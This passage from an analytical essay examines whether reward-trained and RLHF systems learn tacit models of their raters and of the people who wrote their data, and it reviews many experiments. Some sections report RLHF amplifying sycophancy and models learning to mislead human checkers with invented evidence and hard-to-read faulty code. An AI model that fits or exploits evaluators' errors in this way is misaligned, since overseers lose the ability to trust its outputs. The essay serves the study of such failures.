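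*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) tests this gap on small artificial tasks. Each task is a hidden finite automaton, a machine that moves between a few states as it reads symbols. In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The agent sees every symbol but never the state. It chooses about half the symbols, the rest are random, and it receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

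Because the machine is known, Allchin could measure reward separately from how well the network represented the state. Reward was measured as the agent's success rate divided by the best achievable rate, and representation as how well a linear probe could read the true state from the network's activity. The same kind of network learned to report the state when Allchin trained it to do so directly, so when the reinforcement learning agent failed to acquire the state, limited network capacity was not the cause.

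With a deliberately weak training method, the agent scored 0.66 on parity, where random play scores 0.67, and the probe did no better than guessing. Five times as much training made no difference. On a similar task involving remainders after division by three, the extra training raised the score from 0.51 to 0.95, and the probe improved too. A stronger training method did better on both tasks, but its results on parity varied a lot from run to run.

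The main experiment used that stronger method on 153 new automata. In 103 of them, which Allchin calls permutation automata, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. These automata never lose information about earlier states, so the agent has to keep a running count from the beginning. In the other 50, some symbols merge states, and recent symbols are often enough to work out the current state. An automaton failed the state test if the probe achieved, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state.

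| | Automata tested | Failed the state test |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation automata | 103 | 86 |
| Others | 50 | 20 |

An agent trained on reward can fail to learn a hidden state, even one that its network could represent and that would help it earn more reward. For parity, Allchin suggests this happens because a single random symbol later in the sequence makes odd and even equally likely. On average, an early choice then has no effect on the final reward unless the agent reacts to later symbols, so the agent gets almost no credit for keeping count until it is already doing so.

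Most of the agents that didn't learn the state didn't score well either. Among the 106 failures, the median score was 0.48, and only two automata reached 0.85. On tasks that require the state, agents that did well usually knew it. The results are therefore much stronger evidence against inferring a model from selection pressure than against inferring one from success.

The reverse also happened on one task, where the probe decoded the state quite well although the agent scored only 0.41. On another, Allchin edited the activity that encoded the state and checked whether the agent's choice changed as it should. In two of five training runs, the edit worked no better than a random edit of the same size. A model could likewise encode information about raters without using it.

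A rater's name at the top of the page is a far easier cue than a running count, and I expect a solver would learn to use it if doing so helped it enough. Allchin's results suggest the same. In a task involving remainders on division by five, an extra symbol that revealed the state on about one step in ten raised the probe's advantage over guessing from 14 percentage points to 38. Inferring a rater's identity from many faint hints would be more like the hard cases. Developers who want a prover to ignore its raters therefore have some reason to hide who is marking, although this would not address the tastes that all the raters share.

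### When sensitivity counts as a model

Premise 4, that sensitivity to an evaluator is a tacit model, seems to be supported by a famous theorem. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, studied regulators, which act on a system to keep its outcomes steady. In their example, a hunter aims to hit a pheasant every time, whatever angle the bird comes from and whichever way the wind blows. If a solver "regulates" its rater's verdicts, then by the paper's title it must be a model of the rater.

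"Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system" proves a much weaker result than its title suggests. In Conant and Ashby's setup, the system's state and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of how much they vary, is as low as possible. If a regulator gives different responses to the same state, and these lead to different outcomes, it could reduce the entropy by always choosing the response whose outcome is already more common overall. So an optimal regulator's responses to a given state must all lead to the same outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to that state. Its response is therefore a function of the system's state, which is all that "model" means here. Conant and Ashby note that other regulators may do equally well without being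 models, but they call those "unnecessarily complex".

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator that copied the system's state to its output would qualify as a model. The theorem's proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly, so the regulator has nothing to work out. Richens and colleagues add that the function from state to output may be constant. A solver that writes at length for every rater could therefore count as a model of all of them. Low entropy is also an odd standard for a solver, because the outcome would have no entropy if the rater rejected every proof.

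Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a more widely applicable version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. Whenever an agent can keep itself and its surroundings within a set of acceptable states, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment that it updates consistently as it receives new inputs. But the observer supplies the interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one internal state, so the belief that the theorem attributes to it never changes. They contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change as clues come in. The solver that always writes at length is like the doorstop, because the belief about its rater that an observer can attribute to it never changes.

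Wentworth also sets out conditions under which a regulator must build a model. The regulator has to select which information to keep before it receives the problem it must solve, and it keeps as little as it can while still choosing optimally. The possible problems must also be varied enough that any difference in the correct probabilities for the system's states could affect the best choice in at least one of them. Under these conditions, the stored information is equivalent to a full probability distribution over the system's states, given the information received. The two-rater solver hardly meets the condition about varied problems. It only ever faces one question about its raters, whether to write a long or a short proof, so it can store the answer and discard everything else.

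The solver with one rater does have a tacit model in the sense adopted earlier, but an outsider could recover very little from it. They might infer from its proofs that greater length raises the rating, or at least doesn't lower it, but not by how much. Anyone who thinks a model must track the thing it models will reject premise 4 for this solver and accept it, at most, for the solver that reads the rater's name.

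### The version that survives

Selection pressure does not always produce such a model. Some graders have no tastes to fit, some tastes don't depend on anything the system can vary, and training can fail to find even the behaviour that would earn the highest reward. A much more defensible claim is that if evaluators make systematic errors that depend on features the system controls, and training tries those features often enough, the finished system's behaviour will tend to fit those errors.

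A system needs more than selection pressure to form a representation of its evaluators. The evaluators must reward different things, and the system must have some cue to the difference. Tailoring responses to each evaluator must also work clearly better than giving them all the same response, and training must find the distinction. Even then, the system may track only the cue without representing the evaluators.

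The solver with one rater shows that a fixed habit is enough to weaken an audit. But selection pressure on a narrow task gives little reason, by itself, to expect the detailed model of a particular person that manipulation would need. The strength of this pressure in practice depends on how large and consistent real evaluators' errors are.

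## Human ratings as a channel

Developers often ask raters to choose between two answers instead of scoring each one, because choosing is easier and people use scoring scales differently. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then use it to train the policy. This is the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both steps have a simple mathematical description, which shows what the finished system retains about the raters.

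### From choices to a reward model

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model of choice, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out for language models. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y). The probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is then

P(A beats B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))].

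Only the difference between the scores matters. If raters prefer A 80 per cent of the time, the odds are four to one and the difference is ln 4, or about 1.39.

Nobody observes these scores, so the reward model has to estimate them. Its training minimises the average of −log P(winner beats loser), which is large when the model scores the losing answer well above the winning one. If A wins four comparisons in five, the average is lowest when A's score is ln 4 higher than the other answer's. If the reward model fits the data well, the gap between its scores therefore reflects how often raters prefer A, as well as which answer they prefer.

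The formula treats all raters as one person. The reward model learns the same gap in reward between A and B whether four-fifths of raters always choose A and the rest always choose B, or every rater chooses A 80 per cent of the time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same reasoning to raters whose judgement changes with their state of mind, and conclude that the reward model fits an average over those states. Collecting more ratings averages out independent errors around a stable preference, but does not remove a consistent bias in one direction. They suggest that stressful working conditions might produce such a bias, though they have not measured one.

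### From the reward model to the policy

The policy then learns to write answers that score well, with a penalty for moving away from its starting point. If π₀ is the starting policy and π the policy in training, the goal for each prompt is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over those answers. It is zero when the two policies match and increases as they grow more different. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty, which keeps the policy's answers close to the kind on which the reward model is accurate.

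To find the best policy, multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β), then divide by whatever makes the probabilities add up to one:

π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The divisor Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers, so it depends on the prompt but not on any particular answer. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log[π\*(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

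When we substitute this expression for r into the training goal, π₀ cancels and the goal becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. At this optimum, the reward equals β times the log-ratio of the trained policy to the starting policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

That last term disappears when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

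r(x, A) − r(x, B) = β { log[π\*(A | x)/π₀(A | x)] − log[π\*(B | x)/π₀(B | x)] }.

Anyone with the starting and trained weights can compute the probabilities on the right. If training raised A's probability by a larger factor than B's, the reward model scored A higher. Together, the two sets of weights therefore encode the raters' ranking, as far as the reward model learned it.

Suppose the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. The trained policy's odds of A are then the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. With β = 1, a preference of 80 per cent produces a policy that gives A 80 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds become 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Even slight preferences grow:

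| Raters prefer A | Policy gives A, β = 1 | Policy gives A, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% |
| 55% | 55% | 88% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% |

Reading the raters' ranking from a trained policy requires the starting weights. If the starting policy gives A only 1 per cent of the time, training with β = 1 raises this to about 4 per cent. Someone who saw only the trained policy would conclude that raters dislike A, but comparing it with the starting policy shows that training quadrupled A's odds.

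Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more general rule for how training changes the frequency of a trait, such as agreeing with a user's mistake. With a strong penalty, the change is approximately

p(1 − p) × (reward gap) / β,

where p is the trait's frequency at the start and the gap is the difference in average reward between answers with the trait and answers without it. The factor p(1 − p) is the one that held back the earlier solver that hardly ever wrote long proofs.

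The gap averages log-odds, so it can be negative even when a majority of raters favour a trait. Suppose raters prefer the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time in each of nine comparisons, but reject it 99 per cent of the time in the tenth. The log-odds from the first nine add up to 3.6 and the tenth subtracts 4.6, so the reward on average favours correcting the user.

### What the weights reveal about raters

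Where the ranking departs from quality, an outsider who recovers it learns something specific to the evaluators. This fits the definition of a tacit model, except that the outsider also needs the starting policy. The recovered ranking would be noisy, because real training uses a finite number of comparisons and stops at some point, so it only approximates the optimum.

Rafailov and colleagues used the identity to simplify training. They replaced the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula with the log-ratio and fitted the policy directly to the raters' choices. Their method doesn't train a separate reward model, so developers have none to discard afterwards.

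The ranking cannot show whether raters thought both answers excellent or both terrible, because the prompt-only term cancels. Each choice carries at most one bit and comes without a reason. A mathematician might prefer a proof with an outline because it is easier to follow or because it resembles their own proofs, and the reward model would receive the same label either way. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) argues that preference data in general has this problem, because the judgements combine many considerations and developers struggle to know which ones the reward will favour. The ranking also does not show what a different panel would have chosen, or what these raters believe, fear or overlook outside the task.

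Raters may not even have stable tastes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between pieces of text, and the participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that raters' inconsistency in two datasets leaned systematically in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. A reward model trained on such data learns how people responded in one setting, which need not match any stable preference.

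### A model of chemists' intuition

Drug design is a case where the subject is far from human affairs and the ratings come from specialists. Chemists must repeatedly decide which molecules to pursue, and they rely partly on intuition built up over years. Choung, Vianello and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning*, tried to teach this intuition to a neural network using choices made by 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis.

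The chemists saw two molecules and picked the one they would pursue early in a drug search. The question was deliberately vague, to get quick, intuitive answers. In two preliminary rounds, 9 and then 14 chemists each judged the same 200 pairs, plus 20 repeated pairs in a new order and position. Choung and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

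| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between chemists | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Agreement of chemists with their own earlier choices | 0.60 | 0.59 |

When both options are equally common, a kappa of 0.40 means that two chemists agree about 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Earlier studies that used lists of compounds instead of pairs, including *Inside the Mind of a Medicinal Chemist* (Kutchukian, Vasilyeva and colleagues, 2012), had found weak agreement.

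In the main study, the researchers gathered more than 5,000 choices over several months. After every thousand, they selected new pairs on which the network's predictions were most uncertain. They no longer showed the same pair to several chemists, and they treated all the participants as a single rater. The network scored each molecule from a description of its structure. The difference between two scores gave the probability that one molecule would be chosen over the other, as in the Bradley-Terry model, but with molecules in place of answers.

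Choung and colleagues measured the predictions' accuracy with AUROC, for which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.6 after 1,000 choices to more than 0.74 after 5,000 and was still rising. The network also scored about 0.75 on the preliminary rounds, which it had not trained on.

No standard chemical measure had a correlation above 0.4 with the learned score. QED, a common formula for how much a molecule resembles known drugs, had the highest. Some molecules that had passed Novartis's own filters also scored poorly, apparently because of general faults, such as excessive complexity, that are hard to write as rules. Choung and colleagues conclude that the network captured something the usual measures do not.

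The score could reflect good chemistry, the habits of these chemists, or both. It was better than QED at telling approved drugs from molecules that a computer had assembled systematically, which suggests that it reflects some good chemistry. But the drugs were larger on average, and QED did much better when the comparison included only smaller molecules. The study had no independent measure of which molecules were worth pursuing, so it can't separate the quality of the molecules from the chemists' taste.

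The agreement figures suggest that personal taste played a part, because chemists matched their own earlier choices more closely than they matched their colleagues' choices. Pooling the choices would average out much of that taste and keep whatever the group shared, including any shared prejudice. The network therefore probably has a tacit model of an average participant, learned without any text about people. Its scores predict what these chemists will choose, but it can't describe the chemists.

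Others have since treated the same choices as a standard. *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* of language models uses 1,000 of them as test questions to check whether the models' preferences match those of professional chemists. A developer who selected models by that part of the test would select for agreement with 35 people at one company.

Choung and colleagues also used the score to steer a program that designs molecules. They found it useful to stop the program when its scores neared the limits of the network's training data, because beyond that it produced odd and sometimes invalid molecules. No chemist had said they liked such molecules, so the flaw was in the network's model of the chemists. A policy can fit errors in its reward model as well as errors made by its raters.

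### Whose errors does the reward model contain?

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot reward models, clearly shows the difference between the two kinds of error. It examined five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite answers so that each pair differed mainly in one feature. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

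On average, the reward models' preferences correlated positively (+0.36) with having more of a feature, while people's correlated slightly negatively (−0.12). Across all five features, the reward models' choice conflicted with the human majority's 39.4 per cent of the time.

The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers used a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5 per cent of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time. They may have preferred those answers for other reasons, such as better organisation or greater expertise, but a reward model can score well by treating the list or the jargon as the reason. These results are therefore weak evidence that reward models learn people's mistakes, and better evidence that a reward model can learn a shortcut from people's choices that those people would reject.

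Gaebler and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained reward models on preference labels that contained a gender bias, and standard reward models largely reproduced that bias.

Newer reward models still have these problems. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them, including the leader on a standard ranking, with questions on mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge. On questions where a model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion, the models favoured a wrong answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time when the user suggested it. The models were also less likely to pick a correct answer if it began with an admission of uncertainty.

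Several of the newer reward models were biased toward short answers, the opposite of the usual bias. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, but this introduced a new error. On school mathematics problems, the models sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Fein and colleagues largely corrected the biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from the network's internal activity. The same method failed for the bias toward agreeing with the user, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

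Longer answers are poor evidence that a system has learned about people. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes training in which answers grew longer even though written criteria had replaced learned preferences. Criteria that rewarded answers for including particular content carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and longer answers tended to meet more of them.

Fein and colleagues did not test whether policies pick up the biases they found, but Shapira and colleagues ran a test of this kind. For each question containing a user's mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the reward model gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased agreement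 with the mistake on the questions where reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the others.

### Do the answers get past real people?

A policy that exploits a reward model may not fool a person. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by having people check a model's work before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, it wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to check it.

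The evaluators' false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
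| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed the model's actual accuracy. Afterward, the model invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers, and its faulty programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the students' own tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the resulting model misled people far less often.

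These figures need a large qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that it had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88 per cent of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories at all. Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since human judges often lack the full text too, but they had not mentioned this in their paper.

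Chandna and colleagues reran the story task with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full text. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, and reward no longer rose while accuracy fell. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off roughly a third of the programming problems.

So the increases of 18 to 24 points are a poor guide to what ordinary training does. They fit the earlier example of a solver stuck on a problem. When a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't check it, the model has little to improve except how convincing it sounds. Developers can avoid this by supplying the full story, but they have no such remedy when a problem is too hard for both the model and its graders.

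### Expert raters

Developers of a restricted system might reply that their raters would be experts who seldom make such mistakes, so the system would learn only the task. That would be true if the experts' choices depended only on quality, because the log-ratio would then recover a ranking by quality and contain no information specific to the evaluators.

Experts who make no errors can still prefer some correct answers to others. Mathematicians might never prefer an invalid proof to a valid one but, when both are valid, choose the one with an outline 55 per cent of the time. If half of a prover's valid proofs have outlines at the start, training it on these choices with β = 0.1 raises that share to 88 per cent.

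Improving the prover doesn't remove this pressure, although it did help with the earlier rater, who approved all correct proofs equally often. When raters compare proofs, a better prover produces more pairs in which both are valid, so a larger share of the choices reflects taste. Developers can reduce the problem by allowing ties or by giving every complete and rigorous proof the same mark, as Shao and colleagues' experts did.

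Experts also disagree about quality, sometimes in consistent ways. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot responses about mental health. Their reliability scores ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.40 is a common minimum. Some raters were consistently harsher, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and the three differed most on responses about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent approach. One put safety first, another wanted to keep the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture. A system trained on the average of their ratings would learn a compromise that none of them held.

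Mathematicians marking proofs should agree much more often than people rating answers about mental health, a subject that is about people and has no agreed right answers. The Novartis chemists are a closer comparison for a system confined to science, and their agreement was only moderate.

High agreement among expert raters would not show that their ratings are correct, because experts with the same training may overlook the same things. Laboratory tests can eventually show whether the molecules that chemists prefer make better drugs, and a mathematician can check a doubtful prose proof by translating it into Lean. A second panel of similar experts, however, would probably approve the same mistakes.

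## Human-written data as a channel

A prover's training data can still include human writing when a proof checker replaces human raters. AlphaProof, for example, learned from human-written text and proofs before Lean checked any of its attempts. At this stage, training adjusts the weights to make the human-written text more probable, without anyone rating the system. Predicting that text well can still require information about people, because a text depends partly on who wrote it.

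### Why prediction rewards inferring the writer

Suppose Ada and Ben each wrote half of a collection of proofs. Ada ends 90 per cent of hers with "QED", and Ben 10 per cent of his. A system that can't tell their proofs apart should give "QED" a probability of one half. In training, a prediction's error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what came next. With logarithms to base 2, this system's average error is 1 bit. If the input also identified the writer, the average would fall to 0.47 bits.

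The proofs don't name their authors, but the wording can give them away. Suppose Ada writes "we" in 90 per cent of her proofs and Ben in 10 per cent of his. After a "we", Ada is the writer with probability 0.9, so the best prediction for "QED" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The average error is then 0.68 bits. In general, if w stands for a possible writer,

P(next | text so far) = Σ P(w | text so far) × P(next | text so far, w),

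where the sum runs over all writers. The best possible predictor therefore gives the same probabilities as a system that infers the writer and then predicts what that writer will do.

In this tiny case, a network could instead get those probabilities by just learning that "we" makes "QED" more likely. A variable for the writer becomes useful when many clues bear on many later choices, because the network can combine the clues once and reuse the result. The solver with two raters needed a variable only if the raters rewarded different things and it had some clue about who was marking. Human writing usually meets both conditions, since writers differ and their earlier words provide the clues.

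Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested this with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believed one set of statements, some believed another, and the rest believed both, even where they contradicted each other. Each of the 10,000 articles listed ten statements that its author believed, without naming the author. After training a network on the articles, Andreas could identify an author's type from the network's activity with 98 per cent accuracy. Starting the network from its average state on articles by the first type made it write like that type 89 per cent of the time.

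Removing authors' names from the data may strengthen such inference. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) generated text from 32 artificial grammars. They trained some networks with labels on half the texts, showing which grammar had produced each one, and another network with no labels. Having the label at test time reduced prediction error, but the network trained without labels was better at inferring the grammar from a short passage. Given five symbols, it continued the text grammatically 81 per cent of the time, while the network trained with full labels never did. Given 50 symbols, both did so about 83 per cent of the time. The experiment used artificial grammars rather than human authors, but the same could happen with a corpus of unsigned proofs.

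### A chess network that estimates skill

Andreas built the types of author into the data. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, instead used 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The training text contained only the moves, in standard notation such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The network learned to predict the next character. The larger of two versions, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time.

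Probes identified what stood on each square with 99.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network of the same design. Karvonen then erased from the network's internal board a piece that it was about to move. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 to 92 per cent. The network had therefore built a representation of the board and used it to choose moves.

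The next move also depends on who is playing. Chess sites give each player an Elo rating, which is higher for stronger players. A probe estimated White's rating with an average error of 150 points on the trained network and 215 points on an untrained one. Even the untrained network's error was fairly low because most of the players had similar ratings. Karvonen therefore tested whether a probe could separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5 per cent of the time on the trained network and 69.3 per cent on the untrained one. Some signs of skill are thus easy to extract from the raw moves, but training made skill much easier to detect.

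To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen averaged its activity over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted its average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding the resulting vector to the network's activity should make it play as if the players were stronger, and subtracting the vector should have the opposite effect. The network then played 5,000 games in each condition against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. The table shows its win rate, counting a draw as half a win.

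| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The falls are weak evidence by themselves, because many crude changes to a network would make it play worse. The rise from 16.7 to 43.2 per cent is stronger evidence, because random damage would be unlikely to improve its play. Apparently the network could have played better after the random moves but was predicting the moves of a poor player. The skill probe supports this explanation, because it classified 99.4 per cent of 4,000 such games as low-skill.

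A system that had seen only chess moves had a variable for a human trait, and the variable affected what it did. The network could write only chess notation, so it couldn't describe the players in words. No one had rated its moves, either. The random openings show a limit of this variable. No person chose those moves, so the network was tracking the quality of the play and not the person behind it, much as the horse Hans tracked posture. In ordinary games, the quality of the play reflects the player's skill. A chess system that learns by playing against itself has no human players whose traits it could infer.

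### Writers and evaluators

A *writer* is a person who produced training data, such as the Lichess players whose games trained Karvonen's network. None of them judged the network or decided whether to keep it, so they weren't its evaluators. The network's estimate of their skill doesn't show what would impress a person checking its play. Human-written data gives a system models of writers, which describe its evaluators only to the extent that the two groups are alike.

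Kumar and Garrabrant's worry about audits concerns the errors of the people who check a system. A prover trained on human proofs that often omit the case n = 0 will tend to omit it too. A mathematician with the same habit may miss the gap, but one who always checks small cases will catch it, as will Lean. Training to predict human data also reproduces an error only about as often as the writers made it, whether or not a checker would miss it, while training on ratings can make an error more common because raters miss it. One plausible danger is that the two channels combine, with the data supplying a range of human errors and the ratings selecting the ones that raters miss.

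The two groups may overlap because the same mathematicians write the training proofs and mark the system's output. They can also overlap because someone edited the data. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) notes that reviewers shorten and rewrite proofs to fit Mathlib's conventions before accepting them. Both OpenAI's proofs and the Lean code that human researchers wrote for their own projects were longer than Mathlib's proofs and left more assumptions unused. Those differences therefore seem to come more from Mathlib's editing than from machine authorship. A network that imitates Mathlib learns the tastes of Mathlib's reviewers as well as its contributors, and AlphaProof's developers may well share some of those tastes.

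Some writing consists of judgements. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon product reviews. One neuron indicated whether a review was favourable with 92 per cent accuracy, although the network had never seen the star ratings. Fixing that neuron at one extreme or the other determined whether the network wrote praise or complaints. In technical domains, the equivalent texts are referee reports and code review comments. The people who write them may not judge the system themselves, but they do the same kind of work as the people who will.

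Research often uses "annotators" both for people who write questions or sentences and for people who choose labels for existing text, which is closer to rating. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes models that predict each labeller's choices separately, using a shared network with a small component for each person. These models have had mixed results. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which knowing who the labeller was didn't improve on predictions from the text alone. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) found that predictions were notably worse for labellers who often disagreed with the majority. One model also failed to predict the choices of two people who often chose "no relation", apparently because they used that label when unsure. A label carries far less information than a paragraph, so success at identifying writers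 doesn't imply equal success with evaluators.

### Do networks learn about the writers or the world?

Much of what a network learns from human data would be the same whoever had produced it. Karvonen's network tracks the board because the rules make legal moves depend on it. It can also track skill, because players who have made weak moves tend to keep making them. The rules determine which moves are strong, but this tendency comes from the players. Training a system only to win would not reward it for playing worse after a bad opening.

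Probes can't always separate the two explanations. For *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) generated 5 million Othello games by four types of artificial player, each of which chose the legal move nearest its favourite corner 80 per cent of the time. A probe on a network trained on these games identified the type of player with 99 per cent accuracy. However, a probe on a network trained without player types reached 93 per cent, because discs pile up in one corner and so reveal the type of player. By intervening on the network, Baldwin could change which move it rated most likely, but couldn't fully reverse its bias towards the original corner.

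A better control would have many people solve the same problems. A network would train on most of the solutions and then predict the rest, with access to other work by either the true author or someone else. To rule out differences in ability, the researchers would compare only solutions of equal quality. If the true author's work improves the predictions more than someone else's, the network has learned something about writers. Otherwise, the problems are enough to explain its predictions.

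Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, came close to this with students learning to program. They trained a network on successive versions of each program, along with an ID for each student, from which it learned a vector representing that student. Probes of the network's activity partway through a program could predict how much longer the student would work and whether a later edit would move away from the finished version. Replacing the student's ID with someone else's made most of the probes' predictions worse, although the program and the assignment stayed the same. It did not significantly affect predictions of whether the finished program would run.

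Ross and colleagues also had the network continue programs that had failed to run. When they replaced the original student's vector with a strong student's, more of the continuations ended in a working program, but the continuations resembled the original student's work less. The network was therefore using information about individual students, though this information was easier to learn because the researchers supplied the students' identities.

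The reverse control keeps the writer fixed and varies the content. *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026) studied how a network represents Mathlib proofs that do or don't depend on the axiom of choice, a principle that some mathematicians avoid. The study traced 99 per cent of the proofs to 446 authors. The difference between the two kinds of proof remained within each author's work, so style couldn't explain it. The network had learned something about mathematics, though it may also have learned about the authors.

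### When a few people write the data

An older study, *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019), shows how a network can depend on the people who wrote its data without anyone intending it. The study examined three datasets that paid workers had written to train and test language systems. OpenBookQA contains multiple-choice questions based on scientific facts, and CommonsenseQA contains ones about everyday knowledge. For MNLI, workers read a sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither.

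Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a standard language network at the time, with and without a code identifying each example's writer:

| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

Giving the model the writer's identity improved its results on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could easily be chance (p = 0.12). The workers also supplied the answers that training treated as correct, so they were partly evaluators too.

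The researchers then trained BERT to recognise the five most prolific writers in each dataset from the text alone. They measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a writer's examples that BERT finds with how often it is right when it names that writer. The maximum is 1. BERT scored between 0.76 and 0.91 on CommonsenseQA's writers, 0.8 on the worker who had written 24 per cent of OpenBookQA, and below 0.5 on MNLI's writers.

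If a network had learned only science or common sense, it should be as accurate on questions from new writers as on those from familiar ones, unless the new questions were harder. Geva and colleagues held out the examples written by groups of five workers and compared accuracy on them with accuracy on random splits of the same size. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower for all five groups, by between 12 and 23 points. Results on the other datasets were mixed, with drops of up to 10 points on CommonsenseQA and 5 on MNLI, but gains for some groups.

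To check whether the new questions were just harder, they held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved between 10 and 30 per cent of that person's examples into the training set, removing others to keep its size constant. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty alone would not explain. It barely changed on MNLI, perhaps because MNLI was much larger and depended less on a few people.

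If a handful of specialists write most of a restricted system's data, the system may be more likely than a general one to learn to model those writers. Mathlib looks less vulnerable than OpenBookQA because it has hundreds of authors. Developers can test for the problem as Geva and colleagues did, by excluding some writers' data from training and evaluating the system on it.

### What technical text reveals

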